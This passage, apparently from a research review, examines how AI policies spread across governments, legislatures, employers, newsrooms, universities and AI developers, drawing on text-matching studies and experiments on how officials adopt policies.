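Surveillance ordinances are the clearest exception. In 2016 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) began promoting a model bill called Community Control Over Police Surveillance. It requires city agencies to get the elected council's approval, after a public hearing, before acquiring or using surveillance technology. Oakland in 2018 and San Francisco in 2019 put such rules into their municipal codes, and San Francisco also barred its departments from using facial recognition. These ordinances cover AI only when it is part of a surveillance tool, but they are much harder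 to undo than the coalition's sample ban on covert biometric identification, which an agency can delete before it adopts the policy.

State law may limit the AI rules cities can write into their codes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the Illinois and California laws on the most advanced models bar local regulation of AI. The Illinois provision makes regulating those models an exclusive state power. The policies described above are probably safe because they cover cities' own employees, but a city would have a much weaker legal basis for regulating AI companies.

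### Public registers of government AI

San José's inventory is one of many public lists of the AI that governments use. If governments all collected the same information for these lists, a resident could compare one government's systems with another's. Das and Guha looked for convergence among national and international registers and found none that was statistically significant. They also examined whether their 8,368 records could be compared. They left out registers run by single cities, so their results are only indirect evidence about the coalition's FactSheets.

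Every register gives a system's name and the organization responsible for it, and most give its technology, a description and its stage of development. Information that would help someone challenge a decision is rare. Only the United States register has a field for appeals, and risks, legal basis and outside evaluation each have a field in only two registers. The Jaccard overlap between two registers' fields averaged 0.53.

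Shared fields did not make the records comparable. Some registers list systems, while others list projects or uses, so their totals measure different things. Many fields are also empty. The US register covers 21 of the 23 kinds of information that Das and Guha looked for, but on average only 55% of the available fields in an entry are filled in. Argentina's covers five, and all of them are filled in. Registers of the same country also list different systems. The Dutch national register had 1,507 records and an international database had 168 for the Netherlands, but Das and Guha could match only nine between them. They probably missed some matches because names and languages differed.

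Das and Guha recommend a small common core with clear definitions, plus optional modules on subjects such as procurement and appeals. A coalition template could follow the same design, with a few clauses that every government keeps and others that depend on a government's size and powers.

### Model bills in state legislatures

Legislators also borrow text. *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of the ACLU and Brown University, compared 1,804 state and federal bills on AI with three model bills. The first came from Workday, which sells software for hiring and managing employees. The second was the Online Civil Rights Act, from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. The third came from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that writes model bills for state legislators.

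The researchers split each text into sentences and scored pairs of sentences higher the fewer changes it would take to turn one into the other. They called a bill "highly similar" to a model if at least 10 of the model's sentences, each at least 10 words long, scored 80% or more. The bills date from January 2023 to mid-April 2025.

| Model bill | 2023 | 2024 | Early 2025 | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
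| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

That makes at most 25 matches, or about 1.4% of the bills. Drafters rarely copied wholesale from these three models, although they could still have copied from other models or from one another's bills. Five of the 12 matches with the Lawyers' Committee bill were bills in Congress, including the AI Civil Rights Act of 2024. That act followed the model almost sentence by sentence but left out its section on data security. All the Workday and ALEC matches were state bills.

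The Lawyers' Committee released its model in December 2023, but four of the matching bills were introduced that year. The Lawyers' Committee may therefore have taken some of the shared wording from earlier bills. Later amendments could also explain the shared wording, because the researchers used the latest version of each bill.

A threshold can miss copied language, as Connecticut's bill SB 2 shows. In early 2024, The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI* compared a confidential draft of Workday's model with bills in six states and found closely matching language in all of them. Senator James Maroney, who sponsored SB 2, had received the model from Workday and told the outlet that he considered the model's ideas. Key language in his bill matched the model nearly verbatim, but Pham and colleagues found that SB 2 fell below their threshold. Both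 findings can be true, since a bill can copy a model's most important sentence without copying nine others, and Maroney was still revising the bill when the article appeared.

The important sentence in this case limited the law to tools made or modified to be "the controlling factor in making a consequential decision". It appeared with slight changes in at least six states' bills. If an employer uses software to rank 500 applicants and a manager interviews the top ten, the employer can argue that the manager was the controlling factor, so the law does not apply and the employer need not tell the other 490 that software ranked them. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology called this "a loophole that swallows the entire law". Workday replied that a law should treat a decision controlled by AI differently from one in which an informed person remains accountable. That distinction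 is reasonable, but without outside audits the employer largely gets to classify its own decisions.

Workday and its critics both have clear interests here. When the article appeared, a job applicant was suing the company, claiming that its software discriminated by race, age and disability, which Workday denied. The ACLU endorsed the federal bill based on the Lawyers' Committee's model, and one of its lawyers criticized Workday's model in The Record. The sentence matching doesn't depend on these interests, but the ACLU's suggestion that press coverage and opposition helped reduce the number of Workday-like bills in 2025 is a guess, as the ACLU more or less admits in its report.

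Company lobbying can't fully explain the spread. Workday told The Record that it had not lobbied on AI in Illinois or Rhode Island, yet Illinois had three of the nine matching bills, more than any other state. Legislators also shared ideas directly. Maroney led a working group of lawmakers from many states. Representative Clyde Shavers of Washington State worked with Workday and other companies, but he also consulted a legislator in California.

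The phrase also appears in at least one city's AI policy. Dripping Springs quotes a Texas law that gives extra scrutiny to AI systems intended to be "a controlling factor" in a consequential decision. Texas defines the term to include any factor "capable of altering the outcome", which would cover the software that ranked the 500 applicants if a government used it to decide who gets a service. Pham and colleagues found no Texas bill highly similar to Workday's model, so the phrase may have reached Texas another way. The Texas definition closes most of the loophole that nearly the same words can create in another state.

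### From California's SB 53 to New York and Illinois

States have copied one enacted law, California's SB 53, more fully than any of these model bills. SB 53 passed in 2025 and was the first US law on frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models. It requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Developers choose their own methods but must follow what they publish.

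New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter bill. It would have barred companies from deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of death or injury, required reports on more kinds of incidents and imposed higher fines. After the legislature passed it, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to California's SB 53. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, found that the final version copies California's text directly in many places, including key definitions and most of the legislature's findings. Hochul did not explain the change publicly, but Phillips-Robins and Singer think the likely reason was that California's approach seemed less likely to provoke the industry.

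Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. Its strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that trained models using more than 10^26 computing operations, the same thresholds as in the other two states. Illinois also added a requirement for annual independent audits. New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but it was dropped during months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

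| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| Independent audits | No | No | Every year, from 2028 |
| New whistleblower protections | Yes | No | Yes, with an anonymous internal channel |
| Agency in charge | Existing agencies | A new AI office | Emergency management agency |

### One standard, and whom it suits

The case for a shared standard is strong for these laws because developers sell the same model in every state. A company can write one safety framework and use the same definitions throughout, and officials in one state can learn from incidents reported in another. Phillips-Robins and Singer add a political benefit. Opponents of state AI laws had warned that only Congress could prevent conflicting rules, and California and New York weakened that argument by agreeing. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill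 that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) similarly describes the Illinois law as part of a state-led push for a national framework.

Lawyers disagree about how uniform the result is. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three laws a de facto national standard, while *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the Illinois law as an addition to an "emerging patchwork". Each description is partly right, since the core duties are similar but the audits, whistleblower rules and agencies differ. The laws may also diverge further, because New York's new office can add transparency requirements by regulation.

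The case that the standard was built around the largest firms rests partly on New York's final law, which dropped the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models and kept duties that resemble what several leading companies already did voluntarily. Those companies had published their own safety frameworks, some with commitments too vague to audit. Even in Illinois, an auditor checks only whether a developer followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework can pass. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill, and Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that lawmakers amended it to address concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans and others.

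Some of this evidence weighs against industry influence. A revenue threshold of $500 million puts the heaviest duties on the largest firms and spares small ones, the opposite of what one would expect from companies trying to burden their smaller rivals. Three technology trade groups opposed the Illinois bill because of its audits, but it passed. A company that endorses a law may have found it harmless, or may have been willing to accept a stricter one. New York's retreat from its first draft is therefore better evidence of industry influence than Anthropic's and OpenAI's support for the Illinois bill.

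The three states' laws also share gaps. All three define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A risk of 40 deaths falls below the threshold in all three. Phillips-Robins and Singer also note that neither California's law nor New York's specifies how officials should analyze the reports companies send them. The coalition could correct its glossary by posting a new file, but closing these gaps everywhere would take a vote in each legislature or a federal law that replaced all three.

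## Text comparisons: companies, newsrooms and universities

Most companies keep their AI policies private, so researchers can't compare them the way they compared state guidance for schools. The evidence about companies comes mainly from the templates that law firms, employers' associations and vendors offer. These show what wording is available, but not how many companies adopted it or what they changed. News organizations and universities publish more of their rules, but they have unusual reasons to, since a newspaper wants readers to trust it and a university has to tell students what counts as cheating. So their policies may be a poor guide to those of a bank or a trucking company.

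### Four templates for employers

Two law firms wrote very different templates. Fisher Phillips' *Acceptable Use of Generative AI Tools* is a short list of dos and don'ts, while Proskauer wrote a longer policy for a legal database. HR Source, an employers' association, published *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in the Workplace Policy* (2024). Zywave, which supplies software and ready-made documents to insurance brokers and their business clients, published *Generative Artificial Intelligence Usage* (2026).

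| | Fisher Phillips | HR Source | Proskauer | Zywave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved tools | Optional ban on tools outside the IT department's list | Only listed tools, for listed tasks | Listed by department and job; users must also request access | Only approved tools |
| Confidential data | Never | Only with approval | No disclosure of trade secrets or confidential business information | Banned in one sentence, allowed with written approval in another |
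| Human review | Before relying on a response | Before using or forwarding output | Careful review for errors | Before use |
| Disclosure | Tell a supervisor | Don't claim AI work as your own; keep the prompt history | State the intended use when requesting access | Don't claim AI work as your own |
| Personnel decisions | No AI, even as help | Never AI alone; no AI in performance reviews | Only with HR's written consent | Never AI alone; no AI in performance reviews |
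| Discipline | Up to firing, and possible legal action | Up to firing | Up to firing, even for personal use of AI during working hours | Up to firing |
| Agents and connected tools | Written permission to connect a tool to company software | No rule | The tool and its purpose need approval | No rule |

These templates cover very similar topics. FairNow's *Download Free AI Usage Policy Template*, a nine-page document from a vendor of AI governance software, also covers approved tools, data sharing, human oversight and training. The rules differ more. Suppose a manager removes the names from two job applications and asks a chatbot which candidate is better qualified. Fisher Phillips' template forbids this. HR Source's and Zywave's seem to allow it as long as the manager makes the decision, and under Proskauer's it depends on whether HR has agreed. Proskauer's drafting notes give one reason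 for caution, a New York City law that requires a bias audit before an employer uses certain automated hiring tools.

Only Fisher Phillips' template requires employees to volunteer that they used AI. Under the HR Source and Zywave templates, an employee who hands in a chatbot's report without comment may not have broken any rule, as long as they never claimed to have written it.

None of the four deals well with AI agents, which take actions such as sending an email or changing a record. Zywave's template lets employees use AI to "automate repetitive tasks" and requires them to review AI-generated content before using it. This review works for a draft letter, but an agent may send the letter before anyone reads it. Fisher Phillips' limit on connecting AI to company software comes closest to a useful rule, because an agent can do much less without access to the company's systems.

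Some of the wording is also out of date. The Fisher Phillips and Proskauer texts still name Bard, the chatbot Google has since renamed Gemini. This does little harm, because both texts also cover similar products. Proskauer's definition of an AI tool is a bigger problem, since it covers only software that can "independently change its own analytical methods". Read literally, the definition excludes chatbots that don't retrain themselves during use, although the policy is plainly meant to cover ChatGPT.

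### How a clause can break when it moves

Zywave's template shares distinctive wording with two of the others. Its scope clause closely resembles Fisher Phillips', and both cover applications that "mimic human intelligence to generate answers". Its list of personnel decisions matches HR Source's, including the phrase "salary increase/decrease". Both also forbid employees to "conduct, engage in or solicit illegal activities" with AI. This much shared wording suggests copying, but it is unclear who copied whom, because Fisher Phillips' template is undated and all three issuers may have borrowed from an older text.

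Zywave's policy combines two clauses that contradict each other. It excludes any AI tool the company has formally approved from its scope, as Fisher Phillips's does, but it also limits employees to approved tools, as HR Source's does. Taken literally, its rules on checking output and protecting data apply only to tools employees may not use. An HR manager would probably ignore the scope clause and follow the policy's obvious purpose, but an employee facing dismissal for misusing a company-approved chatbot would have a decent argument that the policy didn't apply.

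The exclusion made sense in Fisher Phillips' template, which, according to its opening note, covers tools the company has not provided. But even that template contradicts itself in the same way if an employer keeps its optional ban on unapproved tools. A company that combines several respected templates can therefore end up with a worse policy than any of them.

### Standards and questionnaires

Two general frameworks could also make company policies more alike. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It has four functions: govern (assign responsibility for AI), map (work out where the company uses AI and whom it could harm), measure (test those systems) and manage (act on the most important risks). ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, requires an organization's leaders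 to set an AI policy, assign roles, assess risks and audit their own work. An outside auditor can certify that the organization meets the standard.

Neither framework explains much of the wording in the four templates. The Fisher Phillips, HR Source and Zywave templates don't mention either framework, and neither framework contains a ready-made ban on pasting trade secrets into a chatbot. That ban more likely comes from the older confidentiality policies that all four issuers tell employers to consult or follow. Training and lists of approved tools fit the NIST and ISO approach, but they also fit any ordinary computer policy. The frameworks' influence should be easier to find in documents that employees seldom see, such as a company's inventory of AI systems or its risk assessments.

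Customers and insurers can push companies toward these frameworks by asking about them. A hospital that buys scheduling software can't watch how the seller's staff use AI, but it can send the seller a questionnaire asking whether it has a written AI policy, who is responsible for the policy, and whether it follows NIST's framework or has an ISO certificate. An insurer can ask the same questions before pricing cyber coverage. A small company without a policy then has a good reason to adopt a template quickly, and citing a well-known framework is easier than defending a homemade one.

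Questionnaires put coercive pressure on companies to adopt AI policies even without a law, and they mostly reward being able to answer "yes". For an ISO certificate, an auditor also looks for records that the company did what its policy requires. Companies rarely publish the questionnaires or their answers, so the size of this effect is unknown.

### What 52 news organizations agree on

Newsrooms give a better view of finished policies. In *Policies in Parallel*, Becker, Simon and Crum (2025) studied AI guidelines from 52 organizations in 12 countries, most of them in Western Europe and North America. Eleven of the organizations were in Germany, and only one each in Brazil and India. The researchers contacted 207 leading outlets and professional bodies, of which 127 never replied, 11 had no policy, 7 were still writing one and 10 refused to share theirs. They found 33 of the 52 guidelines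 online and got the rest from the organizations or from other sources, some of them confidential.

The researchers coded the documents using 50 categories, such as whether a guideline requires human supervision or names a forbidden use. For 35 of these categories, two people coded every document independently. They disagreed on 68 of 1,820 pairs of decisions, and their average Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between coders, was 0.94. The coding is therefore reliable, though the coders read 31 of the documents in machine translation.

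| Subject | Guidelines that cover it, out of 52 |
|---|---:|
| Disclosing the use of AI | 47 |
| Permitted uses | 45 |
| Human supervision | 44 |
| Prohibited uses | 35 |
| Data privacy | 28 |
| Protecting sources | 28 |
| Bias in algorithms | 19 |
| Dependence on technology companies | 5 |
| Enforcement | 4 |

The guidelines agree more on principles than on details. Of the 47 that call for disclosure, 39 don't specify where or how to tell readers. Nearly all call for human supervision, but only 34 require it at all times for text and other products. Updates are promised in 33, but only two give a schedule.

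Becker and colleagues call a variable homogeneous if more than 60% of the guidelines are alike on it, and almost two-thirds of their variables qualify. This threshold is low. The promise of updates passes with 33 of the 52 guidelines, but two guidelines picked at random would match on it only about 53% of the time, compared with about 82% for disclosure. Guidelines also count as similar when they omit the same thing, so the 48 with no enforcement mechanism make the field look more uniform. The field may really be that uniform, but a shared omission is poor evidence of copying, because drafters don't need a template to leave something out.

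Commercial publishers were more specific. Thirty of the 39 listed both permitted and prohibited uses, compared with 4 of the other 13 organizations. Those 13 appear to be nine public broadcasters and four professional bodies, such as press councils. Professional bodies have less reason to give instructions for daily work. The study also lists Sveriges Television, Sweden's public broadcaster, as commercial. Reclassifying it wouldn't change the result much, but the comparison is weaker evidence about public broadcasters than it seems.

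The documents may also be more alike than the rules journalists work under. Of the 52 documents, 34 were written at least partly for outside readers, and some organizations had longer internal rules that the researchers couldn't see. Every publisher wants to assure its audience that a human checks the news. Awkward decisions, such as whether an editor on a night shift can publish a translated story unchecked, are more likely to appear in an internal document.

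### Did newsrooms copy one another?

Becker and colleagues think isomorphism probably explains the similarities. Nobody knew what generative AI would do to journalism, and DiMaggio and Powell expected organizations to imitate one another under that kind of uncertainty. Of the 33 guidelines with a known date, 29 appeared in 2023, after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. This timing is consistent with isomorphism, but also with each newsroom reacting to ChatGPT on its own. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't establish the cause.

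Their best argument is a comparison with social media. Earlier researchers found little uniformity in newsrooms' social media guidelines, even though the platforms worked similarly in different countries. If shared technology and professional values were enough to produce similar rules, those guidelines should have been similar too. The argument would be stronger if the same team had coded both sets of documents by the same method, because the social media studies used smaller samples and asked different questions.

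There is also some direct evidence that newsrooms paid attention to their peers. One of the researchers found in fieldwork that the guidelines of the BBC and the German broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk had inspired others. Some publishers kept their guidelines private because they feared looking amateurish next to their peers. That fits the theory well, since these publishers cared how their rules compared with others', but it doesn't show that they copied any particular rule.

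Shared values are a serious rival explanation. Journalists in many countries already believed in accuracy, independence and openness, and chatbots everywhere invent facts. An editor in Oslo and one in Toronto could both require a human check without having read the same document. Becker and colleagues accept that further research is needed to choose between these explanations. They also blur the difference by describing AI as a coercive force that produces similar reactions everywhere. If similar reactions to a technology count as isomorphism, the theory is almost impossible to separate from its main rival.

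Some organizations in the sample owned others. The media group Schibsted appears alongside two newspapers it then owned, Aftonbladet and Svenska Dagbladet, as do Bonnier and its newspaper Dagens Nyheter, and DPG Media and its newspaper de Volkskrant. An earlier study by Cools and Diakopoulos had found that two outlets with the same owner tended to have similar policies. The 52 guidelines are therefore not all independent, and some of the similarity may come from head offices.

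In the study's preprint, Becker, Simon and Crum (2023) also compared the wording of the guidelines, an analysis they left out of the peer-reviewed version. They measured the cosine distance between every pair of texts based on five-word sequences, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no sequence in common). The AI guidelines were typically more than 0.6 apart. Ten general editorial guidelines, used as a benchmark, were mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 apart, so the AI guidelines shared less wording with one another than older newsroom rules did.

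This makes wholesale copying from one template unlikely, but the numbers should be treated with caution. A distance of 0.5 between two texts of similar length would normally mean that about half their sequences match, which is hard to believe of editorial codes written separately in different languages. Translation may also have contributed to the clustering of guidelines by language, because the same software tends to turn similar Swedish sentences into identical English ones. The preprint concluded that Occam's razor favored copying, but the published version drops that argument and gives more space to other explanations.

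### The same newsrooms, counted again

A second study seems to confirm the first. In *Guiding the Way*, De-Lima-Santos, Yeung and Dodds (2024) analyzed 37 media guidelines from 17 countries and concluded that they showed isomorphism. Thirty-two came from Europe and North America. The other five, from Brazil, the Philippines, Hong Kong and New Zealand, all date from May 2023 or later, when many Western guidelines were already public. De-Lima-Santos and colleagues infer that early Western texts shaped the later ones.

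The order of publication is consistent with that, but the sampling weakens the inference. The researchers began with guidelines they knew and followed references and recommendations to find more, so the documents are more likely to be connected than documents chosen at random. The search also depended on the languages the researchers spoke, so they could have missed early guidelines elsewhere. The sample includes bodies that don't run newsrooms, such as the software company Adobe and the British regulator Ofcom.

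For part of the analysis, the researchers used a topic model, a statistical method that groups words that tend to occur together. It produced three overlapping topics, roughly responsible development, editorial values and user protection. The model could not assign some documents to a single topic, which the researchers took as a sign that most guidelines address the same subjects. The overlap may also mean that 37 texts were too few for the method to separate the topics.

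The two studies are not independent either. Nineteen organizations, including the BBC, Reuters and the Associated Press, appear in both, so some of the agreement between the studies comes from examining the same documents.

A closer look at wording would have been more informative, because a shared sentence is a stronger reason to investigate copying than a shared topic. De-Lima-Santos and colleagues quote the same sentence from both the Dutch news agency ANP and de Volkskrant, a warning that AI texts "may look promising" but contain errors and biases. They don't comment on the match. One newsroom may have copied the other, or the researchers may have misattributed one of the quotations.

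ANP's guideline also shows that a shared phrase can be weak evidence of copying. The guideline, from early 2023, describes a "human-machine-human" approach, and Washington State's later guidance for schools describes a nearly identical "Human-AI-Human" model. The Dutch news agency may have influenced American schools indirectly, through conferences and articles, but it seems at least as likely that two groups came up with the same simple idea independently.

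The Center for News, Technology & Innovation's review of 30 papers, *Newsroom Policies for AI in Journalism*, found that newsroom policies rarely give practical advice on buying or using other companies' AI tools. Such advice matters because most contracts let developers change their terms without notice, according to one study in the review. A newsroom could approve a tool based on its privacy terms and later find that they had changed.

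CNTI also reports that later policies borrow from those of richer countries without necessarily addressing local problems, such as poor automatic transcription. A rule that requires reporters to check every transcript may add little work in London, but where the software handles the local language badly, checking could take longer than typing out the interview by hand.

### Newsrooms and universities side by side

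*Local Differences, Global Lessons* (Kaffee, Atanasova and Rogers, 2025) looked more closely at what policies allow, coding the warnings, rules and suggested uses in the public policies of 10 European news organizations and 10 European universities. All ten newsrooms agree on human oversight, but this adds little new evidence because each appears in at least one of the two larger studies. The paper reports that all ten also require staff to disclose AI use, but its table leaves that entry blank for ANP.

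The differences between newsrooms are more useful than the similarities. The Financial Times and the Norwegian tabloid VG prohibit AI-generated photorealistic images, while ANP, Le Parisien and Der Spiegel allow them. ANP and Der Spiegel let AI write articles under human supervision, while the Financial Times, Le Parisien and Süddeutsche Zeitung reserve that work for people. All these outlets would count as supporting human oversight, so a study that compared only that principle would miss differences that readers would notice at once.

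Most of the universities warn about factual errors, privacy and copyright, and most require students or staff to disclose AI use, but they differ on what students can do. KTH in Sweden limits students to predefined prompts and bars them from asking AI to complete an assignment. KU Leuven in Belgium lets students use AI to generate parts of a larger coding assignment only if the teacher explicitly approves. Most of the universities leave the rules for assignments and exams to individual teachers, so students under the same policy may face opposite rules in different courses.

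Comparing newsrooms and universities also helps test whether the technology itself determines the rules. Both used much the same chatbots in the same part of the world, and both adopted rules on oversight, privacy and disclosure, as one would expect if common problems lead to common rules. But three of the ten universities warned about AI's environmental cost, while Becker and colleagues found no discussion of sustainable AI in any of the 52 newsroom guidelines. Several universities also warned that fluent answers can mislead and that a model's knowledge may be out of date. Newsrooms have at least as much reason to worry about those two problems, so the difference probably comes partly from what each profession is used to discussing.

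The university sample is small and selective. Kaffee and colleagues checked 27 highly ranked universities and excluded the 17 without public guidelines. The ten that remained may have had more staff to write a policy, or more interest in AI, than a typical European university.

### Weak wording at American universities

Manikonda and Outlaw (2026), in *Policy Fragmentation or Institutional Alignment*, used software to analyze the AI policies of 130 American research universities in 34 states. They scored each policy by subtracting the number of weak words, such as "may" and "can", from the number of strong words, such as "must" and "prohibited". Weak words outnumbered strong ones in 95% of the policies. The average score was about −8, and the lowest was −63.

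The result probably reflects a real tendency, since many universities call these documents guidelines and leave decisions to instructors. But the measure is crude. "Students may not submit AI-written work" is a strict rule, yet it contains the weak word "may", and Manikonda and Outlaw describe no correction for such cases. "AI can make mistakes" also lowers a policy's score, although it gives nobody permission to do anything. The measure can overstate strictness too, because it counts "should" as strong when many readers would take it as advice. Long documents can reach more extreme scores simply because they contain more words. The 95% figure is therefore decent evidence of cautious language, but it doesn't show that 95% of universities let students ignore their rules.

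Weak wording also has a different effect at a university than in a company. If a university leaves AI use to the instructor and the instructor bans it, a student who uses it can still fail the course. The university's text may be permissive because professors expect to control their own classes. A researcher would need to read the course rules as well to know how strict the university is in practice.

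Manikonda and Outlaw then looked for separate policies at the universities' business schools and found only eight, all at prominent schools such as Wharton and Harvard. The cosine similarity between each school's policy and its university's averaged 0.77 and ranged from 0.59 to 0.99. They judged six of the eight to be different from their university's policy. The exceptions were the schools at Berkeley and Northwestern.

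That judgment is hard to assess because it comes with no cutoff for "different" and no benchmark, such as the similarity between policies from two unrelated universities. The subjects covered suggest a division of labor more than a conflict. The university policies dealt mainly with data security and purchasing, while the schools' policies covered teaching and particular tools. One group of terms in the schools' texts concerned AI agents and the approval of automated work, a subject missing from the employers' templates.

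Manikonda and Outlaw found no separate business-school policy at the other 122 universities, where the general policy presumably covers business students. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that business schools usually write their own. The study also doesn't measure how closely one university's policy resembles another's, so it doesn't show whether universities copied each other, although its data could probably be used to find out.

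### Safety frameworks at AI developers

The companies that build the most advanced AI models are a useful small case because the order in which they published their safety frameworks is public. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. All three frameworks describe dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, commit the company to test for them, and link the results to stronger safeguards. The frameworks are more alike in structure than in wording, since each company used its own names and thresholds.

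At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four later adopters, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, released frameworks or drafts in the month of the Paris summit. As with Ohio's school districts, the dates are too close together to show who copied whom.

Anthropic credited ARC Evals, a nonprofit now called METR, with originating the approach that inspired its policy. That credit is better evidence of how the design spread than the dates are. OpenAI and Google DeepMind could have learned the design from Anthropic's text, from ARC Evals' proposal or from researchers who moved between the companies. Even in a field this small, with every date known, distinguishing those routes would require drafts, emails or interviews.

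## Experiments on how officials adopt policies and how wording affects users

Matching texts can show that two organizations share a source, but they seldom show why officials chose it or how the rule affected the people under it. Experiments can help because researchers can vary one thing, such as whether a mayor hears about a policy, and randomly assign who gets which version. Random assignment also guards against mistaking independent choices by similar governments for learning, a problem that *How do public officials learn about policy?* describes in observational studies. The experiments on officials dealt with zoning, taxes and city letters, and none randomly assigned AI templates to organizations, so their lessons for AI policy are indirect.

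### Whose policies officials will look at

Butler, Volden and colleagues (2017), in *Ideology, Learning, and Policy Diffusion*, ran two experiments within national surveys of US municipal officials. The officials read short descriptions of other cities' policies on zoning and home foreclosures and then had a chance to learn more. Those ideologically predisposed against a policy were less willing to learn about it. They were more willing when the description stressed that the policy had succeeded, or that members of their own party had adopted it elsewhere.

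These experiments measured interest rather than adoption, since an official can ask for more information in a survey and never act on it. But officials who won't look at a policy are unlikely to adopt it. If the same bias applies to AI, a school board that distrusts the teachers' union may never open the union's template, however good its clauses are, and a board that distrusts Moms for Liberty may ignore that group's template. A school boards association with both boards as members would have an advantage over both issuers unrelated to drafting. Issuers would find it harder to overcome the bias by pointing to success, since they have little evidence that their AI policies work.

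### Research evidence for Brazilian mayors

In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) measured policy adoption directly. They worked with Brazil's National Confederation of Municipalities, a nonpartisan membership body, at its 2016 convention for newly elected and reelected mayors. They studied 1,818 municipalities averaging about 21,000 residents. These municipalities are much closer in size to a typical user of AI templates than the cities in Shipan and Volden's smoking study.

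The researchers invited 881 randomly chosen mayors from the group to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. The instructor showed an example letter and explained which features had worked in earlier trials and how large the effects were. Mayors also received a printed summary. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities to ask whether they sent reminders.

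Inviting mayors to the session raised the use of reminders by only about 4 percentage points, compared with a rate of 31.7% in the control group. This is the difference between all the invited municipalities and all the others. Because only 37.9% of the invited mayors attended, the researchers scaled it up to estimate that attending raised use by 10.3 points. This method keeps the enthusiasm of mayors who chose to come from inflating the estimate.

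The estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error of 5.3 points. The data are consistent with effects from about zero to 21 points, and the result narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. However, answers from mayors and tax staff gave similar estimates, which makes it less likely that mayors were just trying to please the interviewers.

Hjort and colleagues think the research findings persuaded the mayors. More than a year later, officials in municipalities whose mayors attended the session, even tax staff, had more accurate beliefs about how well the letters worked. But the researchers acknowledge that a plain recommendation might have worked as well. The session combined findings with an example text and the backing of a trusted association and well-known universities. A school boards association that sends out an AI template provides the text and the backing,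 but usually no findings. A trial could separate these influences by giving some officials the text alone and others the text with findings.

In another experiment, Hjort and colleagues asked 764 Brazilian officials, mostly mayors, to estimate the benefits of an early childhood program in their own municipality. The officials then had a chance to buy the results of a study from Jamaica, Colombia or the United States, using tickets for a prize lottery. They were willing to give up tickets worth about $36 on average. Officials who saw the results moved their estimates closer to the study's findings, and did so more when the study was large. They gave studies from the United States about as much weight as those from the two poorer countries.

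Hjort and colleagues don't treat this as a mistake, and some officials said they thought the United States was the better comparison. But the finding suggests that officials may not automatically discount evidence from a very different place. If officials treat policy texts the same way, a small rural district could adopt a template written for a large suburban one without asking whether it has the staff to carry it out.

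### What American cities kept

*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) examines whether cities used policies after testing them themselves. Between 2015 and 2019, 30 US cities ran 73 randomized trials with the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, which helps governments improve their communications. Most trials tested a "nudge", a small change meant to prompt action, such as a simpler letter about an unpaid fine. Starting in 2021, the researchers contacted every department involved and asked whether it had used the tested version after the trial.

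Cities had kept the nudge in 20 of the 73 cases, or 27%. The table compares adoption rates for different kinds of trials.

| Comparison | First group | Second group |
|---|---:|---:|
| Change to an existing communication vs. a new one | 67% | 12% |
| Largest third of effects vs. smallest third | 38% | 17% |
| Original city contact still employed vs. gone | 33% | 19% |
| Larger cities vs. smaller cities | 32% | 22% |
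| Statistically significant benefit vs. negative result | 30% | 25% |

By far the largest gap in adoption is between existing and new communications. If a city already sent a letter, staff only had to change the wording. If the trial had created a new letter, someone had to arrange for the city to send it again, and usually nobody did. The researchers had asked 118 people, mostly academics and nudge specialists, to predict the results. On average, they expected a gap of 11 percentage points, but the actual gap was 55.

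The researchers did not randomly assign which trials would change an existing letter, so something else could explain part of the gap. However, the gap was similar for online messages, which cost almost nothing to send, and it remained when they compared trials within the same city. Departments that already send letters might still differ from others in the same city in ways the data missed, but routine is the most plausible explanation.

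Cities may have been more likely to adopt nudges that worked better. The most effective third of nudges had more than twice the adoption rate of the least effective third, but each group contained only about 24 trials, so chance could explain the difference. Good results did not guarantee adoption. If cities had adopted every effective nudge, the trials would have improved the outcomes they targeted by an average of 2.70 percentage points, but the actual gain was an estimated 0.89 points.

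DellaVigna and colleagues also asked city employees what would most help them adopt successful nudges. A leading answer was for decision-makers to make them a priority, while stronger evidence and simple reminders came last. They reanalyzed the Brazilian data and estimated that the information session was more persuasive in municipalities that already sent some kind of tax reminder, but they note that another model could also explain this pattern.

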